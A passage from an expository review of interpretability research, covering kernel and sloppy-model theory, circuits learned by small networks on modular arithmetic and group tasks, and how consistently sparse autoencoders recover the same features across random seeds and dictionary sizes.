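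If two layers had exactly the same feature kernel for every pair of inputs, their activations would differ only by a rotation (with some unused dimensions in the wider layer), and every direction in one would have a counterpart in the other that responds identically. But the kernels only matched approximately, and the measure that Vyas and colleagues used, centered kernel alignment, is dominated by the largest patterns. If a feature contributed a component to the kernel that was 1 percent as large as the rest and unrelated to it, removing that feature from one of the networks would lower the alignment score from 1 to about 0.99995. A rare feature of the kind that SAEs are meant to find could therefore be missing at some widths without noticeably changing the score.

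The agreement also weakened as training went on. On ImageNet and on text, narrow networks followed the loss curve of the wide ones at first and then fell behind, with wider networks keeping up for longer. Part of the difference was random variation between seeds, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N and can be removed by averaging the outputs of many networks. Most of it was systematic, and even the averaged outputs of many narrow networks performed worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues call this systematic difference the bias of narrower width.

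They traced it to the kernel modes. They calculated the tangent kernel of trained image networks, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. Its eigenvalues were nearly the same at all widths, but its modes, the patterns belonging to those eigenvalues, were not. In narrower networks, more of the task fell into modes with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. A researcher who compared only the eigenvalues would have wrongly concluded that the networks had the same structure.

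At the end of training, the loss of the ImageNet and Wikitext-103 models fell with width towards a constant, closely following a power law. If finite width were only a small disturbance of the infinite-width limit, standard theory would predict an exponent of 1, so doubling the width would halve the remaining difference. The measured exponents differed from 1 and from each other. An infinitely wide network may therefore model these networks well early in training but poorly predict the size of the errors later. When Vyas and colleagues trained on the same images many times, the loss on the training images didn't converge at any width they tried.

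Vyas and colleagues also caution that their study compares widths at a fixed length of training. Developers usually train larger models for longer. The greater width brings a model closer to the infinite-width limit, but the longer training moves it away, and the experiments don't settle which effect is larger for a modern language model. The researchers suggest that infinite-width networks could help explain the emergence of induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence that has appeared before, but they didn't test this.

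### From kernel modes to features

A kernel mode is a pattern over inputs, while a feature in an interpretability study usually has a name, such as "plural noun". *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) examines whether the two are related in trained networks. The abbreviation stands for neural tangent kernel, and "empirical" means that one computes it from the finished network instead of deriving it for infinite width. If J is a table of derivatives, with one row for each input and one column for each weight, the kernel for a network with a single output is

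K = JJᵀ

Because each derivative runs through all the later layers, the kernel, unlike principal component analysis, reflects how a network uses its activations.

The study covers three networks. Two are single-layer networks that learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They solve it using known wave patterns, and the leading modes of the tangent kernel span the same subspaces as these patterns. The third is Gemma-3-270M, a small language model from Google. On a set of test inputs, its leading kernel directions matched grammatical features better than the same number of principal components did.

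This is the most direct link between the calculable theories and features that a person would recognise, but it is still weak. In each case somebody had specified the features in advance, so the study shows that the kernel contains them, but not that it would single them out in a network nobody understands. In the arithmetic networks, the match is at the level of subspaces. The study also doesn't show that changing a network along a kernel direction would change its behaviour, so it leaves open whether Gemma relies on the directions the study found. Nobody has yet explained the match analytically, even for the arithmetic networks.

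### Directions in the space of weights

The same table of derivatives gives a second matrix, JᵀJ, which compares weights, while JJᵀ compares inputs. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. An eigenvector of JᵀJ is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how much the outputs change when the weights move in that direction.

For example, the network f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. If the correct output is x, any pair with ab = 1 gives zero error. Starting from a = b = 1, raising both weights by 0.1 gives a product of 1.21 and, at x = 1, a squared error of 0.0441. Raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 gives a product of 0.99 and a squared error of 0.0001, which is 441 times smaller. Physicists call a direction stiff if the error grows quickly along it and sloppy if the error grows slowly.

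*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) connected sloppiness with renormalization. It used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily observations can distinguish a model from one with slightly different parameters. (For a fit with squared errors and a fixed noise level, this matrix is proportional to JᵀJ.) In one of the paper's models, particles on a line either stay where they are or hop up to three places left or right at each time step, and seven parameters give the probabilities of the seven outcomes.

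After a single step, all seven parameters are equally easy to measure from the particles. After many steps, the particles' positions depend mainly on three combinations of the parameters: the rate at which particles appear, their average drift and how fast they spread out. Combinations that affect only the skewness or kurtosis of the distribution become harder and harder to measure, just as those properties faded for the clock. Machta and colleagues found something similar in a grid of 64 by 64 spins with 13 parameters. As they observed fewer of the spins, the two combinations corresponding to temperature and magnetic field remained easy to measure, while the others became harder to measure.

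In both models the hierarchy appeared only when the observations became coarser, and Machta and colleagues traced it to the ratio between the microscopic scale and the scale of observation. But they report the same wide spread of eigenvalues in models that have no clear distinction of scales, including models of biochemical reactions inside cells and a neural network from an earlier study. A sloppy network therefore needn't have the distinct scales that renormalization requires.

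The network's behaviour may still have a short description. In these models the eigenvalues fall roughly geometrically, each smaller than the last by a similar factor. If each direction matters a tenth as much as the one before, cutting the allowed error tenfold requires only one more direction. For the components of strength 1/k² in the previous section, the same cut required ten times as many components. Neither sequence contains a gap, but the geometric one can be truncated much earlier for the same small error.

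Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models whose Fisher matrix has eigenvalues of exactly zero. Neural networks normally have such eigenvalues because many settings of the weights compute the same function. The theory describes how the volume of weight settings with a loss below ε shrinks as ε does. For a loss of w², the permitted range of w shrinks as ε^(1/2), and for a loss of w⁴ only as ε^(1/4). In the second case, the Fisher matrix is zero at w = 0, so a count of stiff directions would leave w out entirely. The exponent is half as large as in the first case, so w counts as half a parameter. This exponent, called the learning coefficient, therefore measures a network's effective number of parameters more accurately than a count of stiff directions. But it is a single number and doesn't show which features or circuits those parameters produce.

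Whether a direction is sloppy also depends on the data. If a language model is trained only on English, its weights that respond to Cyrillic letters could take almost any value without affecting the training loss, but they would matter as soon as the model was given Russian text. The same could be true of weights that matter only for a rare and dangerous request, so a direction that is sloppy on ordinary text isn't safe to drop when worst-case behavior matters.

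Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, measured this sort of insensitivity in a small network. It had a reservoir of 500 units, with fixed random connections that feed back into one another, and a trained layer of ten units that summarised the reservoir's activity to predict the next step of a chaotic system. They tested 100 combinations of five settings, such as the strength of the reservoir's connections. Their score is 1 if the settings can't be inferred at all from a summary of what the trained layer encodes, and 0 if they can be inferred as well as from the reservoir's raw activity. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training, but it also reached about 0.85 when they scrambled the targets so that there was no proper sequence to learn. Training therefore produced some of the insensitivity even without a sequence to learn, and a representation can be independent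 of the underlying details without containing anything useful about the task.

The score is also limited because it measures how much information the layer carries about the system's true state, but not the directions in which the layer stores it.

All these calculations use modes, kernels and directions in weight space as their variables. None of the results derives a named feature of a language model, such as "this text is in French", from those variables. Such a derivation would have to show that a few well-learned modes of the model's kernel determine the feature, and that no permitted change to the remaining modes could raise the loss on French text by more than ε.

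## Small networks trained on problems with known solutions

Nobody can list in advance the features a language model should have, so it is hard to check whether two language models have the same ones. Some small tasks avoid this difficulty because exact methods for solving them are known. Examples are adding numbers on a clock face and combining two shuffles of a pack of cards. Researchers can train a network on such a task, write down the candidate circuits and check which of them it contains.

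### Adding with waves

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock, 10 + 3 = 1. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer does this with a modulus of 113. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

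With a modulus of 13, 8 + 6 = 1. At frequency 1, each number is 1/13 of a turn further round the circle than the last, so 8 and 6 sit at 8/13 and 6/13 of a turn. These add to 14/13, a full turn plus 1/13, which is the position of 1. At frequency 5, each step is 5/13 of a turn, so 8 sits at 40/13, or 1/13 after three full turns, and 6 sits at 30/13, or 4/13 after two. These add to 5/13, which is the position of 1 at this frequency.

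The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine. With w = 2πk/n for frequency k and modulus n, it adds two angles using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. A single frequency w would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as high.

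| Distance of c from the right answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 6 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

The right answer scores 0.11 higher than the next-best answer with frequency 1 alone. Using both frequencies increases that margin to 1.31, because the wrong answers that score closest to the right one at one frequency score poorly at the other. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

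Networks trained with different seeds learn different frequencies because the task doesn't favour one over another. According to the general formula in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), any frequency that shares no factor with the modulus solves the problem. If we multiply every number by 5, addition still works, since 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). Renumbering the inputs and outputs this way turns a network that uses one frequency into an equally good network that uses another. Random starting weights don't favour any numbering either, so which frequency a network learns depends on chance differences in those weights and in the choice of training examples.

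### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studied a wider family of tasks, each based on a group. A group is a collection of reversible moves, any two of which combine into another move in the collection. For example, the 120 ways of shuffling five cards form a group called S₅. The network is given two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each move a, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the moves. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one set for each frequency.

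Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the move that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the two matrices then cancel.

S₅ has six basic representations that a network could use. The simplest, called "sign", is 1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, so it can rule out only half of the answers. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 shuffles. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, these two explained 85 percent of the variation in the output scores. Deleting the standard component of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from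 about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Deleting the sign component raised it only to 0.0009.

They then trained 56 networks, covering seven groups with two architectures and four seeds each, and another 50 on S₅ alone. Every network fitted their algorithm, but which representations a network used, and how many, varied with the seed. They called this evidence for weak universality, the claim that networks follow common principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. They rejected strong universality, the claim that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits.

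For addition with a prime modulus, symmetry makes the failure of strong universality almost unavoidable. S₅ is a fairer test because no renumbering of the shuffles turns one of its representations into another, and all the networks could have learned the best ones. Over the 50 seeds, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others were less common, and the largest never appeared. But networks with the same architecture and training data still learned different representations, and a representation's simplicity only loosely predicted whether a network would learn it. The networks learned the standard representation more often than a variant of equal size that performs better for the same total size of weights. Transformers also learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

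Chughtai and colleagues still think that a periodic table of features, like the one Olah and colleagues imagined, may exist for real tasks. But on this evidence, the table would list the features a network might have, and researchers would still have to examine each network to find out which ones it had.

### One algorithm or several?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) challenged the matrix account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They reverse-engineered networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). A coset is a set of moves that share a certain property, such as the 24 shuffles that take the first card to third place. If one shuffle takes the first card to second place, and the next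 takes whatever is in second place to third, the combined shuffle belongs to this coset. A few such facts identify the answer without any matrix multiplication.

Two accounts of the same networks can both seem right because they predict many of the same measurements. There are 25 facts of the form "this shuffle takes card *i* to place *j*", and each is a weighted sum of a constant and the 16 entries of the standard matrix. A network that tracked these facts would therefore use the same subspace of activations as one that multiplied the matrices, and deleting that subspace would ruin the performance of both. This means that two networks can use the same subspace but run different algorithms.

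Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found different algorithms within modular addition itself, using a modulus of 59. They call the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock. Their own discovery, the Pizza, starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket is a direction that depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The factor in front of it sets how far from the centre they lie. The network then needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

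|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The factor makes the score uninformative for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. With a modulus of 12, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Several circles with different frequencies solve this problem, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on all the others. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined was right on only 33 percent of inputs when they restricted it to a single circle, and on all of them with six.

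To see when each method appears, Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where the network weights both inputs equally, to its normal level. They also varied the width from 32 to 512 and the number of layers from one to four. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks the boundary lay at stronger attention, so widening a network could change its algorithm from the Clock to the Pizza. Some networks may also combine the two methods. Among networks that solved the task, only 34 percent of those with one layer and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones had clearly circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the others.

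McCracken and colleagues argue that the variants all follow one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets. A prime modulus has no such cosets, but a neuron with a single frequency still responds to numbers that are close together on its circle. With a modulus of 13 and a frequency of 5, a neuron that responds most strongly to 0 also responds to its neighbours 5 and 8. They call such a set an approximate coset. Adding up the responses at several frequencies then singles out the answer, as in the table above.

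They tested this on many more networks than the earlier studies. With a modulus of 59, they trained 500 networks for each combination of three architectures (Clock, Pizza and a plain network without attention) and four widths. They also varied depth, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights), with ten seeds per setting. Over a wide range of settings, the networks still got every answer right after the neurons were replaced with fitted waves. They also calculated that about ln *n* randomly chosen frequencies should be enough for a comfortable lead, where *n* is the modulus. This is roughly 4 frequencies for a modulus of 59 and 9 for 4,999. The measured number of frequencies grew at about this rate.

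Their results also support the symmetry explanation. When they trained 5,000 networks with a modulus of 66, which isn't prime and therefore has exact cosets, the networks more often learned the frequencies that correspond to those cosets. But a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns every frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), so all seeds share the same set. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

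Part of the dispute is about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. Any wave satisfies their definition of an approximate coset, so the result that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds little to the finding that neurons learn waves. The prediction about the number of frequencies is more substantial because it could have failed. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) goes further and proposes that all these architectures approximate one geometric map, from pairs of angles to their sum. But any network that starts from circles and adds correctly must compute that map somehow, so sharing the map means little more than producing the same outputs.

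The common template is a good effective description if only accuracy matters, and the difference between the Clock and the Pizza is then a fine detail. But that difference affects the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others on each input. With a modulus of 59, a Pizza circle's score has an extra factor that drops to about 0.03 when the two input numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, while the Clock's score has no such factor.

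### The same features in different encodings

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) kept the architecture and data the same but varied how the networks learned. Some networks memorise their training examples first and only much later, often suddenly, begin to get new examples right, which researchers call grokking. Others improve on training and new examples together. The team could produce either pattern by multiplying the starting weights by a constant, with larger weights leading to grokking. They trained networks with ten seeds on addition modulo 113 and with five seeds on classifying 16-by-16 grids of spins as ordered or disordered.

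In the spin task, every neuron in the final layer tracked the energy of the grid, whether the network had grokked or trained steadily. For addition, Manning-Coe and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on one frequency. The measure is 1 if a single wave accounts for all the weights, and 1/2 if the sine and cosine of one frequency contribute equally. The average was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady training. They conclude that the features are the same, but two networks with no frequency in common could get identical values. For addition, the measure therefore shows only that the networks learned the same kind of feature, as in weak universality.

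The encodings differed more. Manning-Coe and colleagues set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, a few at a time, and recorded the accuracy. They define compressibility as 1/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the average accuracy over the whole process. A network that stayed perfectly accurate until it had lost 80 percent of its weights, then dropped to zero accuracy, would have a compressibility of 5. In steadily trained addition networks, smaller starting weights gave higher compressibility but also a higher training loss. After grokking, the size of the starting weights made no significant difference. With stronger weight decay, one version could lose 95 percent of its weights and drop only 5 percent in accuracy, but its neurons were then much less concentrated on single frequencies, so it no longer clearly had the same features.

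This pattern disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 64 to 200, and it never appeared in the spin task. Compressibility showed no relationship with the learning coefficient, the measure of effective parameters from singular learning theory, although one might expect a network that needs fewer weights to have a lower coefficient.

### From arithmetic to language

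The negative results are easier to extend to language models than the positive ones. The Clock and Pizza algorithms show that two networks can learn from the same examples and give the same answers but calculate them differently. This one counterexample refutes the idea that the training data alone determines the circuit, and the idea is unlikely to hold for more complicated tasks. These studies don't show how often language models differ in this way, because Chughtai and colleagues didn't test larger models on practical tasks, and Zhong and colleagues note that they studied only one problem.

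Exact symmetry probably makes arithmetic networks disagree more about features than language models do. An arithmetic network can use frequency 17 instead of frequency 3 and perform just as well, but a language model can't replace its feature for French with one for German and still predict French text. Natural text also contains some patterns far more often than others, whereas an arithmetic network learns only one skill from inputs that occur about equally often. Language models could therefore agree on common features and differ on rare ones, a possibility the arithmetic experiments can't test. The S₅ results are a reason for caution, because the seeds disagreed there even though the group's representations aren't interchangeable.

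At the level of the algorithm, symmetry has the opposite effect. Group theory gives a complete list of possible features and a method for combining them, so it is not surprising that networks follow a common template. Language has no such list, so it is hard to refute the claim that two models draw on the same family of features. Greenspan and colleagues cite the sparse autoencoder as an idea that began in toy networks and became a practical tool, which is a fair reason to study small networks. But when researchers apply a sparse autoencoder to a language model, they have to use its dictionary in place of the mathematical list, and that dictionary comes from a training run with its own random seed.

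## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Researchers can measure how much an SAE's dictionary depends on the random seed by training several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and comparing their dictionaries.

The order of a dictionary is arbitrary, and latent 12 in one might correspond to latent 9,051 in the other. Researchers therefore compare the latents' directions, using cosine similarity:

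cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Most studies count two latents as the same if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. A match at this threshold is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.14.

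### Retraining the autoencoder

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order. They were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest coefficients for each activation and set the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty on the coefficients.

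To pair up the latents, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30 percent.

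The share of unmatched latents fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test, but the latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features a model uses.

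Comparing two SAEs can't show whether a latent usually recurs or almost never does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the others, but few latents were close to this average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

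Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. About half of the latents were stable (52 percent in one comparison and 45 percent in another), and 8 to 10 percent were unstable. As they increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

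They then tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by masking them, which means setting their coefficients to zero. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, so they masked four unstable latents for every stable one. Masking the unstable latents barely changed reconstruction quality and raised GPT-2's loss only modestly when they fed the altered reconstruction back into the model, while masking the smaller number of stable latents did much more damage.

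Automatically generated explanations also differed between stable and unstable latents. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 11 percent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4 percent of the explanations for unstable latents and 32 percent of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar negations.

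The masking test supports a coarse description that keeps only the stable latents, if the measure is average loss. But the test masked randomly chosen groups of latents and averaged over ordinary text, so it doesn't give a worst-case bound.

### One plane, two pairs of axes

Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that different SAEs were often describing the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose that a group of features lies in a plane, and that one SAE describes the plane with the latents

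a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1)

while another uses the same pair of axes turned by 50 degrees:

b₁ = (0.64, 0.77), b₂ = (−0.77, 0.64)

The activation (1, 2) equals 1a₁ + 2a₂, and it also equals 2.17b₁ + 0.52b₂. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so a TopK SAE's training loss is the same for either. (Coefficients can't be negative, so this works only for activations that lie between the axes of both pairs.) An SAE with the older penalty α on the sum of coefficients favors the second description, because its penalty is 2.69α rather than 3α. This may be part of why SAEs of the older type are more stable.

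Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset to check that the mechanism works. It had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general directions and 20 lying in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied a smaller part of activation space than the stable ones. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions really fills, was 59 to 65 percent of the available 768, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. The main directions that the unstable latents spanned in one SAE also accounted well for the unstable latents in others. This is weaker evidence of a shared region than it seems, because even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59 percent of the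 squared length of any direction. More convincingly, a simple classifier trained to tell unstable latents from the rest in one SAE worked almost as well on another, so the unstable latents do tend to lie in the same region. The team doesn't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

### More active latents, fewer matches

The number of latents that may be active at once has a large effect on stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) set this number to 64, 128 or 256 and trained three SAEs at each setting on Pythia-70M, each with 8,192 latents. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs at the same setting. After a billion training tokens, about 64 percent of latents were stable with 64 active, 56 percent with 128, and 3.4 percent with 256.

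Part of the collapse in stability at 256 active latents came from latents that had stopped firing, which made up 69 percent of the dictionary. But even among the latents that still fired regularly, only about 16 percent were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have only 512 dimensions, so a sum of 256 directions can describe almost any activation in many ways, and the limit on active latents does little to single out one dictionary. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement as the number of active latents grew, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

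Lim and colleagues also looked for signs of stability visible in a single training run. The best was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Crowded latents tended to be more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less so, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose axes. When one stable latent was paired with one unstable latent, the stable one was the more crowded 82 percent of the time. Choosing between them by how often they fire was right 61 percent of the time.

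The matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match hardly ever fired together with the original. This is evidence that crowded latents did not pass the 0.7 test merely by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart, and that stable latents are not arbitrary directions within a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the unstable latents are such directions, which these results do not settle.

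### Why the percentages differ

The highest published figure for agreement comes from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, who found a match for 94 percent of latents between SAEs of equal size on GPT-2. They used SAEs of the older type, with a penalty on the coefficients. The main results don't measure the same thing:

| Study | Network | Latents | What counts | Result |
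|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | same partner by encoder and decoder in one other SAE | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | average rate of matches across 95 other SAEs | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | match in at least 95% of the other SAEs | 45–52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | match in both of two other SAEs | 64% |
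| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | several sizes | match in one other SAE | 94% |

A latent that has a 90 percent chance of reappearing in any given run has an 81 percent chance of reappearing in both of two other SAEs. Its chance of reappearing in at least 95 percent of 95 other SAEs is only about 3 percent.

The matching rule can also matter. In the example of the plane, one-to-one matching gives both pairs of latents a similarity of 0.64, so the two SAEs share nothing. If each latent is matched to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, a₂ matches b₁ with a similarity of 0.77, and the SAEs share half. If the sign doesn't count, they share everything. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, report that the choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching makes little difference in large dictionaries. A stricter test also requires the encoder directions to agree. *Stable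 and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) defines one such measure alongside two looser ones for the same pair of SAEs.

The share of SAE latents that are unstable varies widely between networks, even when measured the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 0.5 percent were unstable in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, compared with 47 percent in one layer of Pythia-160M, where the dictionary was four times as large.

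### Changing the size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries describe activations in more detail, most simply through feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of encoding computer files as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three, one of which fired on letters and another on digits. If all changes were like this, a small dictionary would be a coarse version of a large one.

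In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent covers them. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should fire on "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the L direction to the "lion" latent and leaving the L latent inactive. The L latent then has an exception that nobody would guess from its description. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports more absorption in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in SAEs with fewer active latents.

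Absorption is probably not the main reason why sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that when fewer latents are active, absorption becomes more common, yet the features match better across seeds.

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size would yield canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. An added latent that improved the reconstruction contained information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse overlapped with what the smaller dictionary already covered and could replace an existing latent.

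Of the 1,536 latents in one sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close counterpart in the next smaller SAE, which had 768 latents. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Small SAEs therefore miss some features, as well as representing others coarsely.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, and a blue square then activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If the two separate latents have coefficients of 1 and directions at right angles, their coefficients add up to 2, while the combined latent needs a coefficient of only about 1.41. The penalty on coefficients therefore favours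 "blue square" over "blue" and "square", even if the network treats colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73 percent of the time.

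I think the evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence that latents are divisible. The parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the decoder directions, and a network could use "Einstein" as a single unit even if its direction overlaps with those for science and Germany. Settling this would require checking whether later layers respond to the whole or to the parts. Uniqueness held up fairly well in this study, given the 94 percent agreement between dictionaries of equal size. But Leask and colleagues are right that changing the dictionary size does more than adjust the resolution, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task.

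### Features that are curves

Features that aren't single directions could cause both the splitting of latents and the differences between seeds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week. The activations lay along curved, low-dimensional shapes called manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

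An SAE can describe a circle with a few latents that span its plane, or it can tile the circle with many latents that each cover a short arc. Suppose eight latents point to evenly spaced positions on the circle, and only the one nearest the activation is active. The squared error is at most 15 percent of the activation's squared length, and with 24 latents it is at most 1.7 percent. Rotating all the latents by the same angle gives an equally good tiling. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mix the two solutions, and they suggest that the choice of tiling explains part of the instability between runs.

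The 0.7 threshold limits how much this can explain. With eight latents evenly spaced on a circle, every direction in the plane is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so latents from two different tilings always have a similarity of at least 0.92 with their nearest counterpart and would count as matches. A mismatch requires a coarser tiling or a manifold with more dimensions, where covering every direction takes many more latents. Fine tilings would also produce crowded latents that recur, as Lim and colleagues found. However, matched latents fire at closely matching times, which suggests that the tiles in different SAEs don't start at random positions.

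Manifolds could also use up a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as a fixed stock of N latents to divide among features. Feature i appears in a share pᵢ of the data, and describing it with nᵢ latents leaves a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ). The best allocation minimises

Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)  with  Σᵢ nᵢ = N

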